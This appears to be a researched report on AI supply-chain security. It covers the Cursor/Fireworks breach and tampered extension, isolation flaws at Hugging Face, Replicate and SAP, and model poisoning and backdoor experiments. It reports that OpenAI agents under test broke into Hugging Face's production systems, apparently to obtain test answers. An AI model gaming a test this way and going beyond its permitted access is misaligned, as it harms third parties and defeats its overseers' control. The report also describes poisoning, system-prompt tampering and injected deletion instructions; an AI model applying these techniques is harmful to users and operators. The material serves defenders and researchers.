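Cursor's editor includes a coding agent, a model that can read and change a programmer's files and run commands. Cursor kept records, which it calls traces, of some sessions and put them in a storage bucket to share with Fireworks, its supplier for training and inference. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the traces came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train on their sessions.

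A trace can contain a credential even if the programmer never typed one. If a programmer asks the agent why a program can't connect to its database, the agent may open the settings file, find the password and try it, which puts the password in the record of the session. Cursor had not removed all such credentials before sharing the traces. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so some of the credentials had probably been valid for many months when the intruder found them.

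The bucket held traces from fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users and credentials from fewer than 0.01% of its customers, but even one credential can be enough to give an attacker access. Some of the credentials gave access to online office tools that Cursor itself used, which suggests that its own employees were among the programmers whose sessions it had stored.

| What the intruder had | What it allowed | What the intruder gained |
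|---|---|---|
| The key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Reading one storage bucket | Coding sessions, some of them containing credentials |
| Credentials from the coding sessions | Entering some of Cursor's office tools | Support records, archived code, customer contact details and further credentials |
| A credential able to publish extensions | Writing to the server that delivered extensions | Control over a program that users install |

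The office tools also held credentials, including some that customers had sent to Cursor's support staff. A year earlier, Cloudflare's support cases had contained working keys for the same reason.

Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity. The company cancelled the Fireworks key, replaced exposed credentials and shut down some internal services as a precaution. However, the intruder already had a credential that could publish extensions, and it evidently still worked on 29 October. Like Aqua Security and Grafana Labs before it, Cursor had found most, but not all, of the credentials it needed to cancel.

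Anthropic publishes an editor extension (an add-on that gives the editor new functions) for its coding assistant, Claude Code. Cursor's marketplace delivered the extension from a cache, a server that keeps copies ready for download. Rojas quotes Cursor as saying that the intruder placed altered copies "directly on the cache". The intruder therefore did not need Anthropic's account or source code. To users, the altered extension looked like an ordinary update from Anthropic in the marketplace they normally used. If the editor had required a signature that only Anthropic could make, it would have rejected the altered copies.

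Anthropic confirmed that nobody had breached its systems, according to a Microsoft analysis reported in Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). The genuine extension in Open VSX, a public registry from which other editors download extensions, was also unaffected.

CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that users were exposed from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The altered extension collected details about the computer and tried to give the intruder lasting remote access to it. The remote access failed on many machines, partly because of mistakes in the code and partly because a necessary step required administrator rights. At most 5,000 users received the extension, and the intruder could have controlled only some of their computers.

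Uninstalling the extension was not enough, because it had put other files on the computer. Cursor advised users to disconnect any suspect machine from the network and to replace every credential that had been on it. A programmer's computer often holds keys to an employer's systems, so the intruder might have used them to enter yet another company. Cursor has not reported that this happened.

According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, Cursor found that the attack did not affect its production environment, the editor and its official updates, customers' code repositories, Privacy Mode users or the other extensions in the marketplace. Cursor rebuilt the marketplace and moved its inference traffic away from Fireworks.

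The restriction on the first key worked as intended, preventing the intruder from using that key to change any files in the bucket. The write access came from a credential unrelated to Fireworks, and Cursor could have found the danger only by searching the traces.

The contents of the stolen files also explain why, as far as anyone has reported, the thefts at Uber and Notion didn't lead to further intrusions. Uber's environment contained licences, which don't give access to other systems. Notion's transcripts may contain credentials, but most would belong to Notion's customers, so any further intrusion would begin at those companies and might never appear in a notice about Fireworks.

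### What the companies have not established

Fireworks has not explained how an intruder first got its internal credentials. Cybernews and TechRadar both say they belonged to an employee, but the passages of Uber's filing that ITPro quotes refer only to credentials belonging to the service provider. The difference matters to other companies learning from the case, because a second factor at login might have stopped someone with an employee's stolen password but would not protect a key that a program uses by itself.

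It is also unclear which event exposed Cursor's key. The first is an obvious candidate because it involved stored keys, but customers had saved those keys for evaluation jobs, and Cursor's may have been elsewhere. The second reached development machines, and Fireworks worked with Cursor and Notion afterwards. If the intruder took the key in early October, Cursor had about three weeks in which a prompt warning and a cancelled key could have prevented everything that followed. If the intruder took it on 24 October, they got from a read-only bucket to the extension marketplace in five days.

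Nobody has shown that one intruder was behind all of these incidents. Fireworks attributes the intrusions to a financially motivated group that sells access to language models. That motive fits the theft of keys from evaluation jobs, and it could fit the tampered extension too, since programmers' computers often hold keys to AI services. It fits the theft of driving licences less well, although a thief looking for keys might copy anything else that looked valuable. Several parties could also have been involved, because groups in this trade sell what they steal. No known group has claimed responsibility. Other platforms were also attacked in the same weeks, and Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found too little evidence to attribute all those intrusions to a single group.

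## Shared hosting of models: isolation flaws and the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruder who read Uber's data needed Fireworks' credentials. On a shared hosting platform, an attacker may need only an ordinary account if tenant isolation, the separation between customers, fails. This is because customers upload programs that the platform runs on hardware that also holds other people's models. Wiz calls tenant isolation a fundamental premise of the cloud, but it has also failed outside AI. Wiz once found flaws in a Microsoft Azure database service that let one customer read another's databases.

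### Why a platform runs its customers' code

A model's weights are numbers, and getting an answer from them requires a program that loads them, turns the question into numbers, does the arithmetic in the right order and turns the result back into text. The platform can supply that program for common models, but many customers have changed the design or added steps. For example, a hospital with a model for analyzing X-rays may upload a script that crops each image first, and the model will give poor answers unless the platform runs the script. A training job gives the customer even more freedom because the job is itself a program the customer wrote.

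The model file can contain code as well. Many older models are in pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file carries them out. Because an instruction can call a function, whoever made the file can choose what runs on the computer that loads it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* describes pickle as a compressed version of a model, but this leaves out that loading a pickle file does more than unpack data.

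Hugging Face scans the pickle files that users upload and marks the ones it considers dangerous. In 2024 it would still run a marked file on its own machines because, according to Wiz, so many people relied on the format. Since early 2025 PyTorch has by default allowed only a short list of functions when it loads a pickle file, and many models now come in the code-free safetensors format. Both changes protect people who download models, but they do much less for a hosting platform, which still has to run the hospital's script.

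### Containers, virtual machines and separate accounts

The cheapest way to separate customers is to put each program in a container, which packages it with the files it needs. The operating system lets the program see only those files, its own processes and a limited part of the network. However, all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel flaw or a configuration mistake can let a program escape its container and reach the machine itself, where other customers' containers are running.

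A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program that takes over that operating system must still get through the software that runs the simulation, which usually has fewer openings for an attacker than a kernel. Virtual machines need more memory, start more slowly, and make it harder to share a graphics chip.

A platform can also put customers in separate cloud accounts. Because each account has its own identities and storage, this limits what an intruder can reach after escaping from a container, though it doesn't make the escape harder. A careful platform uses all three methods.

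Many platforms manage their containers with Kubernetes, the system that the LiteLLM malware tried to spread through. Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that Kubernetes makes customers hard to separate properly, because it connects their programs to the provider's management services through shared machines, identities and networks divided only by software. One identity with too many rights can then let an attacker move from a customer's program to the controls of the whole service.

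### What Wiz reached in 2024

In 2024 Wiz published authorised research on isolation flaws at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Wiz describes the work as a partnership with AI hosting companies, and it reported the flaws so that the companies could fix them.

The researchers uploaded their own model to Hugging Face, and its code ran in a cluster (a group of servers that work as one system) shared with other customers. A common default setting in Amazon's Kubernetes service let their container obtain the identity of the machine it ran on. With that identity, they could read secrets in the cluster, which might have given them access to other customers' private models. Wiz recommended a setting that keeps containers from obtaining the machine's identity.

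The researchers found a different flaw in Spaces, where Hugging Face users publish small AI applications. A finished application ran in fairly strict isolation, but the system that built it could write to a shared internal store that held many customers' container images (the ready-made copies from which containers start). An intruder could have replaced another customer's application there. Wiz advised requiring a login for the store, even though it was internal, and limiting who could reach it.

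Wiz writes that it could compromise the entire service, but in a shorter summary it calls a supply-chain attack on customers theoretical. The summary is closer to what the researchers demonstrated, which was that they had the access such an attack would need. Wiz sells tools for finding these flaws, and Hugging Face later adopted some of those tools.

A real intruder got into Spaces later that spring. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored there and suspected that somebody had read some of them. The company revoked the tokens involved and notified their owners.

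Replicate lets users upload models as containers. A flaw in the platform would have given an intruder access to all customers' prompts and results, according to Wiz's report, which Vulners quotes. Prompts can be more sensitive than the model itself, since a company may send customers' complaints or unpublished plans to a model that anyone can download. Cyber Security News reports that Replicate fixed the flaw promptly and that no customer data was lost.

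The researchers got furthest at SAP AI Core, a service that companies use to train and run models. Network rules were supposed to stop a customer's container from reaching SAP's internal systems. The researchers got around those rules and found that several of the systems required no password, apparently because SAP had assumed that anyone on the internal network could be trusted. They gained administrator rights over the whole cluster through one of these systems.

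With those rights they could read other customers' training data and code. They could also read the keys that customers had stored so that AI Core could fetch data from their accounts at Amazon, Microsoft and elsewhere. An intruder could have used those keys to enter the customers' own clouds. They could also change container images in SAP's registries, and so could have altered software that SAP ran for its customers.

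SAP took almost four months to fix the flaws. Wiz reported them on 25 January 2024, and on 16 February SAP fixed the first one and replaced the secrets that flaw had exposed. Twelve days later, Wiz got past the fix using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May, and Wiz published its findings in July. Wiz said that no customer data was compromised. It also said that the incident would have been minor if the internal systems had required passwords, because getting around the network rules would then have gained the researchers very little.

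CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* quotes Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, saying that these problems could affect any provider of this kind. Three platforms are a small sample, and Wiz chose them. But they belong to different companies with different products, and on all three a customer's program could reach a system that served all customers.

### One component on many platforms

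A container can't normally use a graphics chip, so many AI platforms install NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects the chip as the container starts. The toolkit needs high privileges on the machine to do this. In July 2025, Wiz and NVIDIA disclosed a critical flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266. The toolkit trusted a setting from the customer's container, so a malicious container could take control of the machine. NVIDIA released a fix, but each platform had to install it, and customers generally couldn't tell whether theirs had.

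Wiz had found another escape in the same toolkit a year earlier. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025), a conference talk about Wiz's research, describes what one flaw shared by the entire cloud ecosystem means for individual providers. In the first of its two case studies, on Replicate, a program that escaped from its container could find the password for a central queue that carried customers' prompts and answers. An intruder could have read and interfered with them.

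The same flaw does less damage on a platform that keeps no such password on the machine or gives each customer its own virtual machine. Although NVIDIA's customers could not prevent the flaw, they could limit in advance what an escaped program would find.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face also processes the datasets users upload, for instance to show a preview on a dataset's page. In July 2026, two flaws in this system let a malicious dataset read files on the company's machines and run code there. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who thinks such systems get almost no security review because teams regard them as plumbing.

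OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that AI agents had carried out the intrusion while it was testing their ability to attack computer systems. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The earliest action investigators recovered dates from 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July.

Hugging Face reported in its first notice, on 16 July, that the agents had moved from one dataset-processing machine to several internal clusters, using cloud and cluster credentials they collected on the way. The agents' access to internal datasets was limited, and the company had found no tampering with public models, datasets, applications or software packages.

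Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content that the agents accessed consisted of five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. The agents also read some technical records of searches on the dataset server, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or applications.

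The intrusion extended beyond the five datasets that some people cite as its size. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which draws on the company's later updates, reports that the agents' targets included an internal database, production clusters and a small set of source code repositories, all of which they reached. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to access stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still opened one secret record, which contained 136 keys.

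The agents also obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its code or to the packages and container images it had shipped, and it saw no database writes from the machines it examined, so the public files apparently stayed intact. The published accounts do not make clear how far the permissions extended or whether they would have covered the models that users download. The agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to alter anyone's model, but a different intruder with the same access might have used it differently.

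It is also unclear whether the agents found the test answers. OpenAI says they broke in to take test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face first used similar wording but, according to Dubach, changed it on 30 July to refer to datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules about what may run on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the early probing had produced many weak signals, each too minor by itself to alert anyone.

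During the investigation, the company tried to analyse the agents' logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another vendor.

### The services in between

The agents worked from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform for AI computing. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, who said the customer had published an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. He said Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way".

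Nolan's article also calls this a breach of Modal itself. Bubna has an interest in denying that, but the other accounts agree with him. OpenAI found no platform-level compromise comparable to the one at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's correction of 30 July attributes the endpoint to an unknown third party. That party had labelled its software CyberGym, the name of a public security benchmark, but that benchmark has no such endpoint.

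OpenAI also found that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI did not name the services. Modal's customer may not be one of the four account holders, since its endpoint required no credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes access to further outside environments.

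None of these accounts gave the agents a privileged route into Hugging Face. According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, the agents came in through a service that processes datasets from outside, and the sandbox had no direct network path to the company's cluster. To prevent this, Hugging Face had to isolate the machines that open strangers' files, which is also the first recommendation in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Checking its vendors more carefully or closing a partner's account would not have prevented the intrusion.

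### What write access to a hub would allow

Many organisations get models from Hugging Face, and their programs often download a model by name without anyone inspecting it. An intruder with write access to the right parts of such a hub could change several things, and users would need a different check for each.

| What the intruder changes | Who receives it | What could protect or warn them |
|---|---|---|
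| A new version of a popular model | Programs that always fetch the latest version | Fixing the version in advance, and reading the model's public history before moving to a new one |
| The files behind an existing version | Anyone who downloads that version again | A checksum that the user recorded earlier |
| Code that comes with a model or dataset | Anyone whose program agrees to run it | Refusing such code, or reading it and running it in isolation |
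| The hub's own software packages | Users who install the next update | A cooldown, and a check of where the package came from |
| A model that the hub runs for its customers | Everyone who sends it requests | Sending the same test questions regularly and comparing the answers |

A checksum from the same website as the model may not reveal tampering, because an intruder who controls the site can change both. A checksum in the user's own files is much better evidence, as is a signature from the model's maker, provided the maker keeps the signing key somewhere other than the hub. A company that stores its own copy of each model avoids the problem after the first download, and could check that download against a copy from another source, such as the maker's website.

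None of these checks would catch a malicious version that appears to come from the model's publisher. An intruder with the publisher's access token could upload one under the publisher's name, and the hub would record it as an ordinary update. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This advice matters most for publishers, because they are the most likely to recognise an upload they did not make.

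Rohit Valia, whose company Tumeryk sells a trust score for models, told SC Media that organisations should also test open models for changes in behaviour. Customers who use a model through a hosting service have few other ways to check it, because they never receive a file to compare. The test results are hard to interpret, because answers can also change when the provider installs a new version or moves to different hardware, and an altered model may answer every test question normally.

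## What an intruder can do to a model: altering it and taking it out of service

An intruder who can write to a model hub can replace the weights that many programs download. But a model's answers depend on more than its weights. For example, a power company might buy an AI assistant to help its engineers diagnose faults. The vendor trained the model on data from many sources and runs it with third-party software, and the power company adds a page of instructions and connects the assistant to its manuals. An intruder with write access to the data, software, instructions or manuals can change the answers the engineers get.

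*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. Without needing access to the control room, an intruder tampers with a document source or a model update, and an operator's AI assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks plausible. The operator, under time pressure, accepts it because it seems to follow the usual procedure.

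### Where write access changes behaviour

| What the intruder changes | Permission needed | How long the change lasts | Would comparing the weights with a trusted copy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Write access to a dataset, or to web pages that the developer collects, before training | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it | No, because every copy comes from the same training |
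| Weights | Write access to the file that the server loads | Until the operator restores the file | Yes |
| Software that runs the model | The ability to get code installed on the server | Until the operator replaces the software | No, unless the software also changed the weights |
| Standing instructions | Write access to a settings file or an administrator's page | Until somebody corrects the text | No |
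| Retrieved documents | Write access to any source the model searches | Until somebody removes the documents | No |
| Tools | Control of a service that the model calls | As long as the model uses the service | No |

An attacker can often change training data without an account on the developer's systems, because much of the data comes from public web pages. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites research finding that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of captioned images, would have cost about $60. Comparing a model's weights with those of a second model trained on clean data would not settle whether the first was poisoned, because training involves chance and even two runs on the same data usually end with different weights.

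Comparing checksums works well for detecting whether somebody altered a model's weights after training, but the operator needs a checksum of the exact version it runs. A company that has tuned a model can't use the checksum of the original on the hub, because tuning also changes the weights.

The software that runs a model handles every question and answer and can change either. The tampered coding extension at Cursor was also software around a model, but its known purpose was to gain access to programmers' computers.

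An operator puts standing instructions, often called the system prompt, before every conversation, for example to list subjects a chatbot should avoid. A change to them can take effect with the next conversation. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had got around its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because the replies were odd. A subtler change, such as a preference for one company's products, could have lasted much longer.

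Many assistants search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find. Anyone who can edit a document in that collection can influence the answers. The same survey cites an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which planting five documents per question achieved a success rate above 90%. This kind of attack affects only questions that match the planted documents, and it ends when the operator finds and removes those documents.

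A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to look up a price or send a message. If an intruder controls a tool that checks a shop's stock and makes it report false shortages, an assistant with permission to place orders may buy goods that the shop already has. The assistant's permissions determine how much harm the false data can do.

### The experiment with 250 poisoned documents

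*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, poisoning a larger model would require more documents, because larger models train on more data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

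They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents gave the models a back door, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger made the models write gibberish.

The back door worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In the poisoned models, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 200. A rise of 50 already indicated visibly worse text.

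In further tests, the researchers resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned two models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attacks' success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In one of the fine-tuned models, this held even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

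The main experiment tested models with up to 13 billion weights, and its back door made them produce gibberish, a behaviour Anthropic itself calls low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. The researchers also did not test whether the back doors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The language-switching back door slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data.

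Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It also argues that attackers struggle mainly to get their documents into the training set, and that the number of documents matters less. This is more reassuring about strangers who post web pages than about intruders at a data vendor, who may be able to write directly to the files the developer will use.

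### What later experiments add

The closest follow-up shares two authors with the original, so it is not fully independent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents were meant to make the agent run a program the attacker chose.

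The back door survived the clean training. With 0.1% of the original data poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate for a single attempt would be lower, but the researchers argue that an attacker gets many attempts once an agent is in use. The trigger in this test was text that could occur naturally on the victim's machine. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the figure was 10.5%. Larger models were easier to poison, and the poisoning did not noticeably lower their scores on ordinary tests.

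But 0.1% of the data was about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier experiment. The largest model still sometimes issued the attacker's command when the rate was only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier experiment.

The effect of poisoning may depend on more than the number of poisoned documents. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity varied with its size and with how far training had progressed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the amount of clean data can matter in fine-tuning. The poisoned examples in that study produced a tendency to answer in German, and when there were few of them, too much clean data weakened it. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even when the researchers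 added up to 400,000 clean examples.

Fine-tuning sets are often small, so an intruder at a company that prepares them may need to change only a few examples. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set, produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in 38.8% of cases on average across 12 models. The models' scores on three standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the originals.

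Further training on clean data sometimes removes such a back door. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that the persistence of simple back doors fell to 0% in one model and below 5% in another. Back doors made with another method, BadEdit, persisted better in larger models, but they worked only about half the time. A company can't rely on routine updates to remove a back door, because it won't know which kind it has.

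### Three attacks outside the weights

An application usually surrounds a model with a small program, called a wrapper, which prepares the question and formats the answer. The wrapper reads its settings from another file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) paired a wrapper with a settings file so that neither would look suspicious when checked alone but together they would change the model's answers. They assume that a malicious developer publishes both files with a genuine model and that the victim downloads the bundle. The attack also needs a secret key that is not in the published files. To supply it to the running program, an attacker must already have some access to the victim's system or the help of someone who does.

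Arif and colleagues tested the method with 15 models and used only harmless changes, such as adding a banner. In the main test of five models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of the outputs. Testing many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because the wrapper edits the text after the model has finished writing. The order of recommendations changed in only 17% of outputs, since many answers contained no list to reorder.

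Scanning the files and filtering suspicious output lowered the attack's success rate, but it stayed at 68% or higher. Signing only the weights, and not the wrapper and settings, also left most of the attacks working. Signing the entire bundle blocks the attack, but as with signed packages, the user must accept only the original maker's signature, because a malicious publisher could sign its own bundle.

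*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the second attack, which takes place during training. A runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations, often accepts extensions that make it faster on a particular chip. Some of these extensions can read and change the numbers used in training. The researchers assume that the victim installs a malicious extension and that an accomplice adds at least one marked image to the training data. The extension finds that image and greatly increases the image's influence on the model.

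On three sets of images, one poisoned image made the model misclassify 92% to 98% of pictures containing the trigger. Without the extension, the same attack worked at most 3.2% of the time. The abstract gives the increased rate as 100%, slightly higher than in the main results.

Filters caught most of the poisoned images when these made up at least 2.5% of the data, but the same filters caught none when there was only one. Five malware scanners also raised no alarm, though the researchers acknowledge that the scanners had no rules for malware of this kind. The attack changes the weights, but the developer has no clean copy to compare them with, because the model was altered while it was being made. Rahaman and colleagues propose a defence, which they have not built, that would repeat some training steps on a separate runtime and compare the results.

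The back-door tests used small image classifiers, so the success rates may not apply to language models. The researchers also used the extension on language models of up to 7 billion weights, but mainly to hide the training run's settings in the finished model for an accomplice to recover. An extension's access also depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime, which the researchers used, gives a training extension wider access than the other runtimes they discuss.

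The third attack targets image generators, which typically start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The same noise, request and settings can produce the same picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the software that supplies the random numbers in three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. It assumes that the attacker can already run code in the victim's system.

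The generator reproduced the attacker's chosen picture exactly in every trial when the attacker knew the user's request in advance. The attacker had much less control without knowing the request. In that case, the pictures scored 0.22 to 0.28 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise was genuinely random. In a separate test, 98% to 100% of the attacker's pictures passed the generator's safety filter.

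The paper calls the attack inherently undetectable, and checking the weights would not reveal it. But comparing the installed software with the official version could reveal the replacement, and a user might notice that repeating a request always gave the same picture. Taking the random numbers from a hardware device stopped the attack in the tests, but it would not stop an intruder who used the same access to replace the finished picture.

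All three attacks require the victim to run the attacker's code, as the LiteLLM and TanStack malware did. An intruder in that position could also steal credentials, which are easier to sell than control over a model's answers.

### Taking a model out of service

An intruder who can delete files can delete a model's weights. If the weights are public, the operator can download them again, perhaps within hours. A privately tuned model is harder to replace, because the operator needs either a backup or the training examples to repeat the tuning. The intruder can also make the weights unusable by encrypting them, and then offer to sell the key.

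A backup helps only if the intruder can't delete it too. In 2014 an intruder got into the Amazon control panel of Code Spaces, a company that stored source code for programmers, and demanded money. When the company tried to regain control, the intruder deleted most of its data and backups, and Code Spaces went out of business.

An intruder can also make a model unavailable without deleting anything. Model providers usually limit how many requests a customer may send or how much it may spend. An intruder with a stolen key can use up that allowance, and the provider then refuses the customer's own requests. The security company Sysdig warned of this in its 2024 report on LLMjacking and estimated that a thief could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The thief may not intend the interruption and would probably prefer the key to keep working. The customer can restore service by cancelling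 the key and asking the provider for a new allowance.

Sabotage during training is harder to diagnose. The *(A)iSpy* paper includes an attack that stops a model from learning properly, and failed training runs are common enough that engineers might look for an ordinary mistake first. A back door that makes a finished model produce gibberish could also disable it for some users. Anthropic notes that an attacker could put the trigger on a website so that a model becomes unusable when it reads the page.

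A defender may also stop a service because of a breach. Notion disconnected from Fireworks, although the intruder had not shut down Fireworks' service. Fireworks stopped some customers from uploading and downloading datasets while it secured its systems. Users may see the same error message as when an intruder shuts a service down, but the model is usually intact, and the company can choose when to stop, switch to another provider and restart once it is satisfied that the service is safe. If an intruder caused the shutdown, the company may have to rebuild the model or regain control of the account before it can restart.

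An intruder might provoke such a stop deliberately. A company that finds an unfamiliar credential on a server holding its model may have to take the model offline until it has checked everything, even if the intruder changed nothing. A second provider makes a stop less disruptive if the company's software can work with that provider and the provider does not depend on the same compromised vendor.

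### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another by threatening to disable AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang led the data-labelling company Scale AI at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other state. That state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rival states therefore have a strong reason to stop any such project. They could use spies or cyberattacks to spoil a training run and, if that failed, attack the data centre or its power supply. Since each state knows this, none should expect to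 complete a bid for dominance undisturbed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation of the major powers.

A rival may find it easier to reach a project through its suppliers than to get past the project's own defences. Stuxnet, for example, reached Iran's enrichment programme partly through contractors.

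Stuxnet is also a reason for doubt, because Iran replaced its centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Sabotage of an AI project might likewise only delay it. A developer can restore weights from a backup and restart training, but a data centre that took years to build is much harder to replace. Lasting damage may therefore require physical attacks, which could start a war between nuclear powers. A government might not believe its rival would take that risk.

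Timing is another weakness of the nuclear analogy. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everybody can see. Here a state must act before its rival succeeds, without knowing for certain how close the rival is. It may wait until the threat is useless, or act so early that it attacks an ordinary commercial project. Better training methods could make this harder to judge, because a rival might make rapid progress without building more data centres.

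Secrecy also makes it hard to threaten a cyberattack believably. A state has to convince its rival that it can get in, but any specific proof helps the rival find and close the opening. The state can make a general threat without revealing its methods, but the rival may discount it.

The paper proposes several ways to make deterrence more stable, including clear rules on escalation, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what each project is doing. Nuclear powers also live with uncertain thresholds, which is a point in the paper's favour. Its case is stronger if the aim is to make a race slower and riskier, because that requires only a reasonable chance of successful sabotage. Preventing a determined state from ever finishing would require sabotage to succeed repeatedly.

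### Why no victim has reported an altered model

No victim of the 2026 vendor intrusions, from LiteLLM to Fireworks and its customers, has reported that an intruder altered or disabled a production model. There is no well-known confirmed case elsewhere either.

The nearest case is probably Amazon Q, a coding assistant, in July 2025. An outsider got malicious instructions for the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of its editor extension. Amazon said that a mistake in the code prevented it from running and that no customer resources were affected. The intruder changed the software and instructions around the model but not its weights. The change to Grok's instructions did affect a production service, but xAI did not blame a vendor in its account.

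Some tampering could have gone unnoticed. A back door may have no effect until its trigger appears, and the experiments show that ordinary tests can miss it. After a breach, investigators usually look first for stolen data and credentials. The law requires many companies to notify people whose personal data was stolen, but often does not require them to report that a model was altered if no personal data was exposed.

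Outages are much harder to hide than tampering because users notice when a model stops answering, although a company might mistake sabotage for a technical fault or keep the cause private. Intruders also have less to gain from altering a model than from stealing keys, which they can use or sell at once. To profit from a back door, an attacker must eventually use it, and every use risks discovery. The lack of reported cases is therefore fairly good evidence that vendor intrusions have rarely disabled models, but much weaker evidence that patient intruders have rarely made small, targeted changes.

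## Segmentation: limiting what a compromised vendor can reach

To alter or delete a model, an intruder usually has to get from the systems a vendor can use to the system that holds the model. Segmentation divides systems, identities and data so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Hotel key cards work similarly. A thief who finds a guest's card can enter only that guest's room and perhaps the gym, unlike a thief who finds the manager's master card, which opens every room.

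Customers usually can't prevent a break-in at a vendor, and segmentation doesn't make one less likely, but it does limit what the attacker can reach. Cursor, for example, had no say in how Fireworks' cloud host protected its machines, but it could decide what a stolen Fireworks key would give access to.

### What a company can separate

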